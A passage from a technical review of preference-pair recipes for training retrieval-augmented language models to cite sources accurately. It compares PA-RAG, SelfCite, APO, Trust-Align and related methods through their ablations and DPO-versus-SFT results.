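### PA-RAG: wrong citations corrected in place

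In *PA-RAG*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024) made separate sets of preference pairs for incomplete answers, distraction by irrelevant documents, and wrong citations. Their questions come from ASQA and two collections of mostly short factual questions, WebQuestions and Natural Questions. All three datasets list the short answers that a response should contain.

The team first needed answers that were nearly perfect. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a question, up to five documents that together contain all of its short answers, and the short answers themselves as hints. The citations in its responses were still unsatisfactory, so the team corrected them automatically in a procedure called citation rewrite:

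1. TRUE checks whether the cited documents support each statement.
2. If they do not, software tries other combinations of the supplied documents, of which there are 31 when there are five documents.
3. If they do, software checks the citations one by one and removes the irrelevant ones.

Wu and colleagues kept only responses that contained every short answer and whose citations were all accurate. They used 58,858 of these for supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

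The 11,788 pairs on incompleteness use one of these corrected responses as the preferred answer. To get the rejected answer, the team hid some of the useful documents from the model being trained and kept its response if a short answer was missing. The training input includes all the documents, so the rejected response looks as if the model had overlooked some of them.

For the 13,399 pairs on distraction, the team added four unhelpful documents, two on the same subject and two retrieved for other questions. ChatGPT wrote the preferred answer without these documents, and the rejected answer is an incomplete response that the model wrote with them. Because the two answers were written from different sets of documents, software has to renumber the citations to match the training input.

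In both sets, the worse response is the one missing a short answer. One published example asks for the name of the pirate in *SpongeBob*. The expected answers are Patchy and Burger Beard, and a response that names only Patchy is rejected. But in the pairs from Natural Questions, the rejected responses contained only 9% of the expected answers in the incompleteness set and 6% in the distraction set, which suggests that most of them missed the answer entirely.

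For the 22,525 citation pairs, the model answers again after training on the other two sets. The team keeps responses that contain all the short answers, uses citation rewrite to find and correct the faulty citations, and cuts each response off just before the faulty citation. The input is the question, the documents and this unfinished response. The preferred output is only the corrected citation, and the rejected output is only the faulty one. For the moons question, the input would end with "Saturn has the most moons of any planet", the preferred output would be "(A)" and the rejected output "(C)". If the model had cited A and C, the preferred output would still be "(A)".

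No text follows the citation in a pair like this, so the loss can act only on the citation. The rejected citations are also clearly worse, with 26% to 27% recall and 12% to 13% precision in all three sources, against 100% on both for the preferred citations.

The drawback of this precision is that the statement never changes. If no combination of documents supports it, there is no correct citation to prefer, so the citation pairs cannot train a model to leave out an ungrounded sentence. The other two sets don't train it to refuse either, because their inputs always include documents that contain the expected answers.

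Natural Questions supplied 21,241 of the citation pairs, or 94%. The three sets add up to 47,712 pairs, though Wu and colleagues give the total as 48,700. As in Trust-Align, the rejected outputs all come from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, and the team also trained two other models on them.

### SelfCite: several citation sets for the same statement

Chuang and colleagues build their preference pairs without reference answers or an attribution checker. They start with 2,000 document-question pairs and LongCite-8B, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite individual sentences in long documents. The model writes an answer with citations, then samples ten possible sets of citations for each statement, with added randomness to increase variety. The sets often repeat, since in the team's benchmark tests an average of only 4.8 remained after they removed duplicates.

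A citation set's score is the log-probability that the model gives the statement when it sees only the cited sentences, minus the log-probability when it sees everything except those sentences:

score(E) = log p(s | E) − log p(s | D without E)

Here s is the statement, E is the set of cited sentences and D is the whole context. The score is the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the statement's probability drops when the cited sentences are removed, which shows whether they are necessary. The second measures how well the probability holds up when only the cited sentences remain, which shows whether they are sufficient. Both are relative to the probability under the full context, which cancels in the sum.

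Suppose the model has written "Saturn has the most moons of any planet" and gives it a probability of 0.20 with all three passages in view. The scores of three possible citations might be:

| Citation | Probability with only the cited passages | Probability with only the other passages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
| A, C | 0.17 | 0.02 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 |

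The score clearly separates A from C, but it slightly favours citing both. Passage C adds nothing the reader needs, but including it can make a sentence about Saturn slightly more probable, and the formula has no penalty for extra citations. ALCE's precision measure would count C as irrelevant. Chuang and colleagues limit the problem by balancing the citation lengths in each pair and excluding any citation set of more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

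For each statement, the highest-scoring set replaces the original citations. The corrected answer becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. If the model originally cited C for the statement about Saturn, the two answers differ only in that citation.

The preferred and rejected answers can have similar scores. In a published example, the model summarized a government report, and one of its statements drew on three sentences. The best set of citations included exactly those three and scored 0.578. The original citations missed one of them and included an irrelevant sentence, but scored 0.547. The score ranked the two correctly, but the resulting pair does not record how close they were, so training treats it like a pair with a large difference. Trust-Align, by contrast, discards its mildest errors.

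Well-known facts are also likely to give a weak signal. If the model has learned in training that Saturn has the most moons, the statement stays probable even without passage A. If its probability without A is 0.15 instead of 0.02, the score for citing A falls from 2.08 to 0.06. The scores of other candidates would also be closer together, and small fluctuations could determine which is highest.

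In SelfCite, the model that wrote the answer is therefore also the judge, and it doesn't check whether the statement is true. If the model had written "Jupiter has the most moons", the procedure would look for the citation that best accounts for that sentence, and would probably choose B.

### How the four kinds of pair differ

| Recipe | Input besides the question and passages | Preferred | Rejected |
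|---|---|---|---|
| APO | Earlier statements, if any | "Saturn has 274 known moons, the most of any planet (A)." | "Jupiter has 274 known moons, the most of any planet (A, B)." |
| Trust-Align | None | "Saturn has the most moons of any planet, with 274 (A)." | "Jupiter has the most moons (B, C)." |
| PA-RAG, citation pairs | "Saturn has the most moons of any planet" | "(A)" | "(C)" |
| SelfCite | None | "Saturn has the most moons of any planet (A)." | "Saturn has the most moons of any planet (C)." |

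The two answers in a pair may also come from different models. In Trust-Align, GPT-4 writes most of the preferred answers and LLaMA-2-7B writes the rejected ones. In PA-RAG's pairs on incompleteness and distraction, ChatGPT writes the preferred answers and a LLaMA model writes the rejected ones. The preference loss responds to any consistent difference between the two sides, so these pairs can teach a model to sound like GPT-4 or ChatGPT as well as to use its documents better. In APO, a single model writes both answers, although the different prompts may still cause differences in wording. The citation pairs in PA-RAG and SelfCite avoid the problem because both answers use the same words and differ only in their citations.

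Using the same wording in both answers also limits what a pair can correct. A model trained only on pairs that differ only in their citations receives no direct signal to drop a fabricated detail, add a missing point or refuse. Only pairs that differ in content can give that signal, and of the four recipes, only Trust-Align includes refusals as preferred answers.

Trust-Align and PA-RAG use reference answers to decide what a complete answer contains, so their pairs partly reward agreement with an outside standard. APO and SelfCite don't use reference answers. They need only questions and documents, which makes them easier to apply to a new subject, but neither would detect that passage B is out of date.

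### Automatic pipelines, reward models, noise and human judgement

*A3* (2025) is also a fully automatic pipeline, so it needs no people to compare answers. Such pipelines make large datasets cheap to build, but their mistakes are unlikely to be random. An automatic judge that misreads a certain kind of sentence will probably misread it each time, and training will reinforce the mistake. Human raters make mistakes too, but several raters working independently are less likely to make the same one.

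*RAGferee* (2025) turns existing question-answering data into pairs in which the more grounded answer is preferred, and uses them to train reward models rather than training the answering model directly. As in GopherCite, a reward model can score answers outside the training data, which a fixed set of DPO pairs cannot do. The quality of those scores depends on how the pairs were labelled.

*RAC* (2026) generates rejected answers by adding noise during decoding, when the model selects each token, to make the answers unfaithful to the context. APO also makes answers worse on purpose, but does so by describing the desired mistake in words. With either method, an answer that happens to remain faithful would be a mislabelled example unless a later check removed it.

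Developers can also alter the documents instead of the answers, for example by replacing a fact with a false one so that the retrieved context contradicts the model's memory. Preference pairs built this way train the model to be faithful to the context.

Ando and Harada (2026) based their pairs on human judgements of which sentences need a citation. The four recipes above mainly test whether a statement or its citation is good, and do little to test whether the statement needs a source. For example, if an answer about moons ended with "Astronomers may well find more", some readers would want a source and others would consider a citation clutter, and an attribution checker cannot settle that disagreement.

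ALCE penalizes every uncited sentence, so a model that learned from people which sentences don't need citations could score lower on the benchmark even if its answers became more pleasant to read.

Human judgement is expensive, however, and Ando and Harada's training set has 1,206 pairs, about one for every 79 in APO.

| Recipe | Raw material for the pairs | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|
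| APO | Good and bad statements that a model writes on instruction | The prompt behind each statement, after a Self-RAG critic has screened the originals |
| Trust-Align | Errors that a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B made on 69,503 sets of documents | Reference claims and TRUE, with a severity formula to select the pairs |
| PA-RAG | Incomplete answers and faulty citations from the model in training | Lists of expected short answers, and TRUE for the citations |
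| SelfCite | Ten sampled citation sets for each statement | The model's own probabilities with and without the cited sentences |
| A3 | Automatically generated training data | An automatic pipeline |
| RAGferee | Existing question-answering data | Groundedness in the documents |
| RAC | Answers decoded with added noise | The procedure, which treats the noisy answer as the unfaithful one |
| Ando and Harada | Sentences that may or may not need a citation | People |

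## Which features of the pairs decide what the model learns?

The recipes differ in so many ways that comparing the finished models cannot show which difference mattered. Ablations come closer to showing this, because the developers leave out one feature of the pairs, retrain the model and compare the scores.

### Which errors the rejected answers contain

Li and colleagues ran their ablations of APO on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and scored each version on ASQA:

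| Version of APO | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.6 | 65.0 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Complete method | 40.5 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| No fabrications | 40.4 | 69.3 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| No mistaken syntheses | 40.2 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| No ASQA questions | 38.8 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Whole answers instead of statements | 38.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 67.1 |

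The published table mislabels the scores before preference training as "Our Method", which makes every ablation look like an improvement on the full recipe.

Preference training raised citation F1 by 7.7 points, and removing the pairs with fabricated statements eliminated about half of that gain. Removing the pairs with mistaken syntheses did not change F1, and removing those with omissions lowered it by 0.8 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the synthesis pairs still help under human evaluation. But their evaluation only classified the errors in 50 faulty answers from the model trained on all the pairs, where 48.4% of the errors were fabrications and 6.5% were mistaken syntheses. They did not classify the errors of a model trained without the synthesis pairs, so mistaken syntheses may be rare even without that training.

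ASQA supplied only 9% of the questions used to build the pairs, and leaving it out lowered F1 by 1.8 points. Training on the other questions still raised it by 5.9 points, so most of what the model learned about citing transferred from other subjects.

The model trained on whole answers scored 4.1 points lower than the one trained on single statements. Well-cited statements may have hidden unsupported ones in the same answer, but the two versions may also differ in training strength, because the same β has a different effect when the loss averages over statements.

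Some of these differences could be due to chance. The main text of the paper mentions no repeated training runs. ASQA has 948 test questions, and if the scores of single answers vary with a standard deviation of 35 points (an assumed figure), the average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Testing both models on the same questions cancels some of that error, but results would also vary between training runs. When Li and colleagues replaced their loss with three others, including IPO, F1 stayed between 70.5 and 70.9. Differences of four points are therefore probably real, while those below one point are weak evidence.

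The ablations of Trust-Align are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues grouped their five error types into answer, citation and refusal errors, and removed one group at a time from the training data for LLaMA-2-7B. Their main measure, the Trust-Score, is the average of three F1 scores, for answer correctness, for citations, and for answering and refusing the right questions. Each cell below gives the Trust-Score, then the citation F1.

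| Training data | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.5 / 83.9 | 51.8 / 51.3 | 44.8 / 48.4 |
| No answer errors | 66.1 / 81.2 | 50.4 / 46.2 | 41.8 / 38.3 |
| No citation errors | 66.0 / 81.5 | 50.8 / 46.9 | 43.3 / 42.8 |
| No refusal errors | 66.2 / 81.9 | 51.3 / 48.1 | 42.7 / 41.2 |
| No added samples for any error | 66.0 / 81.2 | 50.0 / 45.9 | 42.5 / 40.3 |
| Pairs from a GPT-4 critic | 66.2 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 48.9 | 40.6 / 42.4 |

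Removing one group lowered the Trust-Score by 0.5 to 3.0 points, while removing all unanswerable questions from training lowered this model's score on ASQA by 11.4 points. The choice among error types therefore matters much less than whether the data include refusals.

Song and colleagues conclude that every error type is important, but the drops in each metric did not closely match the error type removed. On all three test sets, removing answer errors lowered citation F1 more than removing citation errors did. On ASQA, the F1 for answering and refusing correctly fell by 2.8 points without the refusal errors, but it also fell by 2.4 without the answer errors and by 2.2 without the citation errors. Removing the three types separately lowered Trust-Score on ASQA by a total of 4.3 points, but removing all the samples that target these errors lowered it by only 1.5.

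One explanation is that many faulty answers contain several errors, so a pair chosen for its bad citations may also teach the model something about content. Another is that removing any of the pairs weakens the preference training as a whole. The complete model answered 65.3% of the ASQA questions, while every reduced version answered between 77% and 79%, close to the 80.2% of a model trained with SFT alone. If the second explanation is right, these ablations mostly measure the effect of the amount of preference data rather than the types of errors in it.

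Some of the differences are also no larger than the noise. The fully trained LLaMA-2-7B model appears in two of the paper's tables, with a citation F1 on QAMPARI of 49.4 in one and 51.3 in the other. Its Trust-Score differs between the tables by 0.7, more than the 0.5 drop on the same test set from removing the refusal errors. As with APO, the main text mentions no repeated runs.

The pairs in the last row of the table come from a different source. Instead of collecting a model's own mistakes, this pipeline had GPT-4 repeatedly find and correct errors in answers, and used the results to make preferred and rejected answers. Trust-Align's pairs beat the GPT-4 pairs by 1.3 points on ASQA, 1.8 on QAMPARI and 4.1 on ELI5. On ASQA, the GPT-4 pairs did as well as Trust-Align's pairs did with one error group removed, and gave a higher correctness score (54.9 against 52.5), but their citation F1 was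 5.5 points lower. Trust-Align has an advantage on citation F1 because TRUE, the checker that scores the citations, was also used to build its pairs.

### How hard the rejected answers should be

A model learns little from a rejected answer it would never write, so developers look for "hard" rejected answers, though they disagree on what makes an answer hard.

Li and colleagues deliberately left easy errors out of APO, which they define as statements that are both irrelevant to the question and unsupported by their source. But APO's irrelevant-source pairs are close to these easy errors, because their rejected statements have no support in the training input. These pairs are common, since every fully supported statement produces one, and none of the ablations in the table removes them.

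Song and colleagues rank rejected answers by the severity of their errors and keep the worst half, which they call "hard negatives", meaning badly wrong. This gives every pair a clear preference, and the rejected answers are still plausible because a fine-tuned model wrote them. But the ranking tends to discard slight citation errors in good answers, which may be the errors a well-trained model still makes.

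*ROSERAG*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, measures difficulty by the model's own probabilities. They give a small model the question, the documents and the correct answer, and have it explain how the answer follows. They keep an explanation only if the model answers correctly after reading it. These explanations are the candidates for the preferred response, and the model's ordinary responses are the candidates for the rejected one. To make the hardest pair, they choose the preferred candidate to which the model assigns the lowest probability and the rejected candidate to which it assigns the highest. For the moons question, the rejected response might be a confident "Jupiter, with 92", and the preferred one an explanation that passage A is more recent, which the model would rarely produce unaided. The two responses need not be worded similarly.

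The team tested the selection with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 questions from HotPotQA, which requires facts from more than one document. After training without selection, 30.6% of the model's answers matched the expected answer exactly. Training on the hardest pairs raised this to 34.8%, a gain of 21 questions. Selecting only the preferred or only the rejected responses gave about 33%. The easiest pairs, in which the model already favoured the correct response, gave 26.6%, no better than the 27.2% it scored with retrieval and no training.

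The pattern is consistent, but it comes from short answers without citations, and length may account for part of it. A response's probability shrinks with every token, so the least likely explanation will often be the longest.

Liu and colleagues also trained with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. Three other losses gave similar results, but like ORPO, they all include a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. Such a term can limit displacement, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusals, so the gains from hard pairs might be smaller under DPO alone.

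### When style gives the better answer away

The two answers in a pair can be hard to rank by how well the evidence supports them but easy to tell apart by style, for example when different models wrote them. Ablating error types would not reveal that the trained model had learned the style, because the same models wrote the answers in every version of the data.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al.) built its pairs to put groundedness above style because reward models trained on general preference data judged grounded answers poorly. On the ContextualJudgeBench benchmark, when the documents did not contain the information, a reward model trained on 80,000 general pairs scored a refusal above an answer in only 8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. General pairs rarely reward a refusal, so the model had learned to prefer answering. Reward models trained on RAGferee's 4,000 pairs scored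 the refusal higher in 66% to 83% of the same cases.

To make those pairs, the team collected answers from many open models, including Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and had DeepSeek-V3 label each answer for relevance and factual support. They sampled the pairs so that each answering model had a balanced share of the preferred and rejected answers, which makes knowing which model wrote an answer less useful for predicting whether it was preferred. A weakness of the labels is that they all came from one model and the team did not compare them with human judgements.

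They also trained the reward models without the documents and stopped using factual support as a criterion for choosing the pairs. Accuracy on 500 of their own held-out pairs fell from 77–83% to 51–55%, barely above chance, so wording alone was a poor guide to which answer was better. They did not train a version without the balancing, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed.

In some preference datasets, a judge can often identify the preferred answer without the retrieved documents. On RAG-RewardBench, a synthetic benchmark meant to test judgements about such documents, four general reward models chose the preferred answer in 67% to 74% of pairs. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents, the models still chose it in 64% to 70%. Most of the preferred answers must therefore differ from the rejected ones in some way that a judge can see without reading any source.

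Developers could run the same check on citation pairs by training a classifier to guess the preferred answer without seeing the documents. Trust-Align's pairs might well fail, because the preferred and rejected answers come from different writers. PA-RAG's citation pairs should come closer to passing, because the only remaining clue is how many passages each answer cites.

### One kind of preference at a time

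PA-RAG trains a model on preference pairs in three stages, first for informativeness (complete answers), then for robustness (ignoring unhelpful documents) and finally for citation quality. Wu and colleagues separated these goals because they conflict. The informativeness pairs reward the model for using more of its documents, while the robustness pairs reward it for ignoring some.

They tested other arrangements of the informativeness and robustness stages on LLaMA-2-7B, without the citation stage. The scores are the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the response. None of the training data came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

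| Preference training after SFT | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 42.8 | 54.6 | 68.5 |
| Informativeness only | 44.0 | 47.8 | 60.1 | 71.6 |
| Robustness only | 25.9 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Both sets mixed together | 33.7 | 37.8 | 61.4 | 45.7 |
| Robustness, then informativeness | 44.7 | 47.1 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| Informativeness, then robustness | 46.4 | 48.0 | 63.0 | 72.4 |

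Reversing the order lowers scores by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, which is small for a single run. Mixing the sets lowers them far more, and robustness training alone nearly halves the score on TriviaQA. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that has not yet learned to use documents cannot tell which ones to ignore, so it ignores most of them. Likelihood displacement could cause a similar fall if training made both answers in each pair less likely. Scores fell least on Natural Questions, which supplied about 90% of both sets, so the harm was mainly to performance on questions unlike most of the training data.

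Wu and colleagues measured how each stage affected citations for three models on four test sets, so these effects are better documented than any in the ablations of APO or Trust-Align. Informativeness training raised citation recall in all 12 combinations of model and test set but lowered precision in 10, even though its preferred answers had perfect citations and its rejected answers had a citation precision of about 70% to 76%. The models seem to have learned to say more and cite more, but not to cite more carefully. Robustness training then raised precision in 11 of the 12 combinations.

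The citation stage raised precision and citation F1 in all 12 combinations, with F1 gains of 0.9 to 3.9 points. Correctness changed by about a point at most, as expected when the two sides of a pair differ only in the citation. The 12 results are not independent, because the three models learned from the same pairs, but a consistent gain is better evidence than a gain of the same size in one run.

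Each of the four training stages, including SFT, needs its own settings, and Wu and colleagues call the search for them cumbersome. The citation stage always comes last, and the test of stage order measures only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the citation gains would last through further training on content. Precision fell during informativeness training, which suggests that some of the gains would be lost.

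## Does preference optimization improve citations more than supervised fine-tuning?

Preference training requires a second dataset and at least one more training run, so it is worthwhile only if more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would not have improved the citations as much. Many published results leave this unclear because they compare a model that had only SFT with one that had SFT and then preference training. The second model has trained for longer on more data, so it might have improved under any sensible loss.

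### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs a control arm in which the same fine-tuned model continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. Both arms then start from the same weights and train on the same preferred answers, but only the preference arm also trains on the rejected ones.

SFT and preference optimization often need different training settings, which can still distort the result. For PA-RAG, Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the first two preference stages and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the citation stage. Tuning one method carefully and running the other only once will favour the tuned method. Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds, and the scorer should not have helped label the preference pairs.

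Trust-Align, APO, PA-RAG and SelfCite all include some comparison of preference optimization with supervised fine-tuning. Cao and Wang (2025) designed the experiments in *Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models* specifically to compare the two, using four open models of about 4 to 12 billion parameters.

| Study | Starting model and preferred answers in the SFT arm | Settings | Scorer |
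|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (Trust-Align) | Main text does not say | Not given for the SFT arm | TRUE, which also helped build the pairs |
| Li and colleagues (APO) | Same model, same preferred statements | Not given for the SFT arm | TRUE; a Self-RAG critic and the prompts labelled the pairs |
| Wu and colleagues (PA-RAG) | Same preferred answers, but the starting model is unclear | Not given for the SFT arm | TRUE, which also labelled the citation pairs |
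| Cao and Wang | Same model; SFT arm sees only the best of eight sampled answers | Same for both arms | The same checker that labelled the pairs |
| Chuang and colleagues (SelfCite) | Same model, same preferred answers | Several variants of the preference arm, one SFT run | GPT-4o, which took no part in labelling |

None of the five reports repeated training runs in its main text, so a difference of a point or two means little.

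### How much the preference stage adds

In PA-RAG and SelfCite, SFT accounts for most of the improvement in citations. Wu and colleagues report that PA-RAG raised correctness by an average of 14.0 points, citation recall by 49.8 and citation precision by 39.6, but these figures compare the finished models with models not trained for the task. On ASQA, SFT raised LLaMA-2-7B's citation F1 from 25.7 to 72.8, and the three preference stages raised it to 77.2. Across three models and four test sets, SFT added an average of 40 points of citation F1, and preference training added another 5.4 on average and at least 3.8 in every case.

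Correctness, by contrast, improved more with preference training than with SFT. With LLaMA-2-7B, SFT raised the share of expected short answers by an average of 2.7 points over the four test sets, and preference training raised it by 6.6. The chat model could already answer questions, so learning the citation format did little to improve its answers.

The SelfCite results also show a much larger gain from supervised fine-tuning than from preference optimization. Chuang and colleagues tested it on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries about long documents, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given one worked example, had an average citation F1 of 19.7. LongCite-8B, the fine-tuned version that SelfCite starts from, reached 73.8. Preference training with SimPO raised this to 77.9 and left the correctness of the answers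 almost unchanged, at 69.8 compared with 69.6.

The quality of the SFT data also mattered more than the preference stage. When the team replaced the original SFT data with 11,000 automatically labelled examples, the fine-tuned model scored 65.7. SimPO raised this to 69.9, still below the 73.8 that the model reached with the original SFT data and no preference training.

Developers can also get much of the gain without a preference stage. When Chuang and colleagues used SelfCite to choose among ten citation sets for LongCite-8B's answers, F1 reached 77.5 with no further training. SimPO mainly removed the need for this selection when the model answers a question. Adding the selection step to the SimPO model raised F1 to 79.1.

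In other experiments, the preference stage improved citations more than SFT did. Cao and Wang report that Llama-3.1-8B's citation score rose from 32.6 with a prompt alone to 37.0 after SFT and 71.8 after DPO. In Li and colleagues' experiments with APO, citation F1 on ELI5 rose from 16.5 with prompting to 18.2 after SFT and 25.2 after preference training. On StrategyQA, whose questions have implicit reasoning steps, SFT added 5.0 points and preference training added 9.2.

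The widest comparison comes from Trust-Align. Song and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned version and a DPO version of nine models and tested each on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, which gives 27 comparisons. The DPO version had the higher Trust-Score in 26 of them and the higher citation F1 in 25. With LLaMA-3-8B on ASQA, citation F1 was 80.95 for the supervised version and 88.26 for the DPO version.

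The average gain in citation F1 was 4.8 points, and 21 of the 27 gains were larger than 2 points, which is about the difference between the paper's two citation scores for the same LLaMA-2-7B model on QAMPARI. The other parts of the Trust-Score improved less reliably. The F1 for correctness rose in 18 comparisons, and the F1 for answering and refusing the right questions rose in 17. Better citations account for about 60% of the average 2.6-point gain in Trust-Score.

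DPO lowered Trust-Score relative to SFT only for LLaMA-3.2-1B on ASQA, from 60.9 to 58.9. That model's citation F1 rose from 73.1 to 79.4, but it answered only 41.7% of the questions with DPO, compared with 63.8% with SFT, and its correctness and refusal scores fell. DPO lowered citation F1 only for the two smallest Qwen-2.5 models, also on ASQA. The score fell from 57.5 to 52.4 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 71.1 to 66.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while their correctness scores rose by 11.9 and 8.5 points. Averaged over the three test sets, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's citations were no better with DPO than with SFT.

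Refusals complicate these comparisons. Citation F1 evidently excludes refused questions, because a prompted LLaMA-3-8B scored 86.5 on ASQA while answering only 1.5% of the questions. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing questions it would cite badly on, and LLaMA-3-8B answered 56.4% of ASQA questions after DPO, compared with 69.0% after SFT. Refusals cannot explain all the gains, however. Phi-3.5-mini answered the same share of ASQA questions after DPO as after SFT, but its citation F1 was 2.6 points higher after DPO. LLaMA-3.2-3B answered more questions after DPO, and its citation F1 was 8.6 points higher.

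Song and colleagues label the comparison arm "only SFT", which suggests that the DPO models had extra training. Their results are good evidence that adding a DPO stage helps, but weaker evidence that it helps more than another round of SFT would.

### Training on the preferred answers alone

The other four studies include the control arm, in which the model trains with the SFT loss on only the preferred answers. The table gives citation F1, except in the rows for Cao and Wang, which give the average probability that a statement follows from its cited document.

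| Study, model and test set | After the first SFT stage | More SFT on preferred answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-13B, ASQA | 63.5 | 61.4 | 71.2 |
| Same model, ELI5 | 18.2 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B, ASQA | 72.8 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Same model, WebQuestions | 73.1 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Same model, Natural Questions | 71.5 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
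| Same model, TriviaQA | 62.8 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| Chuang and colleagues, LongCite-8B, HotpotQA | 64.1 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| Cao and Wang, Llama-3.1-8B, SCIFI | 37.0 | 45.9 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B), SCIFI | 36.6 | 47.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SCIFI | 35.6 | 45.8 | 57.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, SCIFI | 33.4 | 43.3 | 49.7 |

The scores for PA-RAG's SFT arm are calculated from its published recall and precision.

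Preference training scores higher than SFT in nine of the eleven rows. In APO's ASQA experiment, further SFT lowered the model's citation F1 by 2.1 points and its coverage of the expected answers from 36.6% to 29.0%. One possible reason is that the SFT arm lost some of what the first stage taught. APO's preference training returned to the earlier SFT examples at intervals, but the description of the SFT arm mentions no such replay.

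On ELI5 the order is reversed, and the SFT arm leads by 7.3 points. The citation scores in Li and colleagues' March 2024 preprint contradict their claim that every preference method they tried improved on the SFT baseline. However, the SFT arm gave less complete answers, covering 10.6% of the expected claims, compared with 13.0% before the extra training and 13.5% after IPO, one of the preference methods. A model that makes fewer claims may find it easier to cite them, though the team did not test this.

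In PA-RAG, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred outputs matched preference training on WebQuestions and trailed it by 4 to 6 points on the other three test sets. Wu and colleagues write that they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat for this comparison, which could mean the original chat model or the version already trained in their first SFT stage. If they used the original, the preference-trained model had the advantage of 58,858 extra training examples.

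The study by Cao and Wang comes closest to comparing the two methods on equal terms. They first trained each model with SFT for three passes over 4,000 examples from SCIFI, a collection of texts with citations to Wikipedia. For each example, they then sampled eight answers and scored them automatically for content and citations. The SFT arm continued training on the best of the eight, while the DPO arm trained on pairs drawn from all eight, with each answer used in one pair. Both arms made one more pass over their data, with the same learning rate and batch size.

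The DPO arm's citation score was 6 to 26 points higher, a gap too large to be noise on a test set of 1,000 examples. Its content score, which measures agreement with a reference text, was also higher for three of the four models and only 0.4 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B, so citations improved with little or no loss of content.

These gains carried over to questions unlike the training data. On ASQA, the Llama model had a citation score of 49.9 after extra SFT and 62.0 after DPO. On ELI5, the scores were 31.2 and 51.3, while APO's result on the same test set had the opposite order. Every fine-tuned version had lower content scores on both sets than the original model with a prompt, but the drop was smallest after DPO.

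DPO's advantage over SFT depended on how the model produced its citations. In the results above, one model wrote the text and citations together. Cao and Wang also tried two models in sequence, one for the text and one for the citations, and a single model that wrote an uncited draft and then repeated it with citations. Across the three designs and four models, DPO had a higher citation score than SFT in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B with the draft-and-repeat design, where DPO scored 32.9, SFT scored 44.6, and the model before either kind of training scored 35.6.

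### What the rejected answers contribute

DPO's advantage may come from information in the rejected answers that the preferred answers lack. PA-RAG tests this fairly directly, although for completeness and not citations. Wu and colleagues constructed the preferred answers in the informativeness stage in the same way as the data for the first SFT stage, so the model had little new to learn from more SFT on them. More SFT raised the share of expected answers the model gave on ASQA only from 38.0% to 38.9%, while DPO with the same preferred answers raised it to 44.0%, presumably because the model learned from the rejected answers which of its own omissions to avoid.

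They then continued training both arms on the robustness pairs, which teach a model to ignore unhelpful documents. The SFT arm fell to 32.2% and the DPO arm rose to 46.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. But their list of settings does not mention this SFT arm. If they kept the learning rate from the first SFT stage, it was ten times the DPO rate, which could explain some of the forgetting.

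In SelfCite's HotpotQA comparison, SFT and SimPO had almost the same citation recall (68.8 and 69.4) but differed in precision. SFT on the improved answers left precision at 77.3, close to the starting value of 77.9, while SimPO raised it to 82.3. An SFT example shows which sentences to cite but doesn't identify a sentence the model might wrongly cite. A rejected answer can do this, and the random citations that Chuang and colleagues added to balance length gave the model more examples of what to avoid.

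Their other experiments show that rejected answers can easily do harm. Without length balancing, SimPO lowered precision to 62.9 and F1 to 60.5, below both the SFT arm and the starting model. When the team made rejected answers by randomly shifting the citations in good answers, training on these pairs cut F1 from 64.1 to about 42. They argue that random shifts do not resemble the mistakes a model normally makes and so give it no useful guidance.

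Cao and Wang found a similar sensitivity when they varied how the eight sampled answers differed, from the same text with different citations to eight different texts with one set of citations each. Llama-3.1-8B's citation score ranged only from 44.1 to 45.9 with SFT, but from 50.7 to 76.2 with DPO. The best results came from two or four different texts.

Training on the pairs that differed only in citations gave a citation score of 64.0, but the content score unexpectedly fell to 16.1, from 19.6 before the extra training. DPO does not directly preserve the words that the two answers share. This drop is not inevitable, since PA-RAG's citation-only stage and SelfCite both left correctness almost unchanged. The learning rate may matter, as PA-RAG's citation stage used one fifty times smaller than Cao and Wang's.

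On Cao and Wang's combined measure, which counts a statement only as far as its source supports it, DPO beat the SFT arm with two of the four mixtures and lost with the other two. Cao and Wang chose the best mixture for each method from these results and then used it for the other three models. This may make DPO look better than it is for Llama, because a method whose scores vary more gains more from picking the best. This is less of a concern for the other models, because their results weren't used to choose the mixtures.

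### How much is simply more training?

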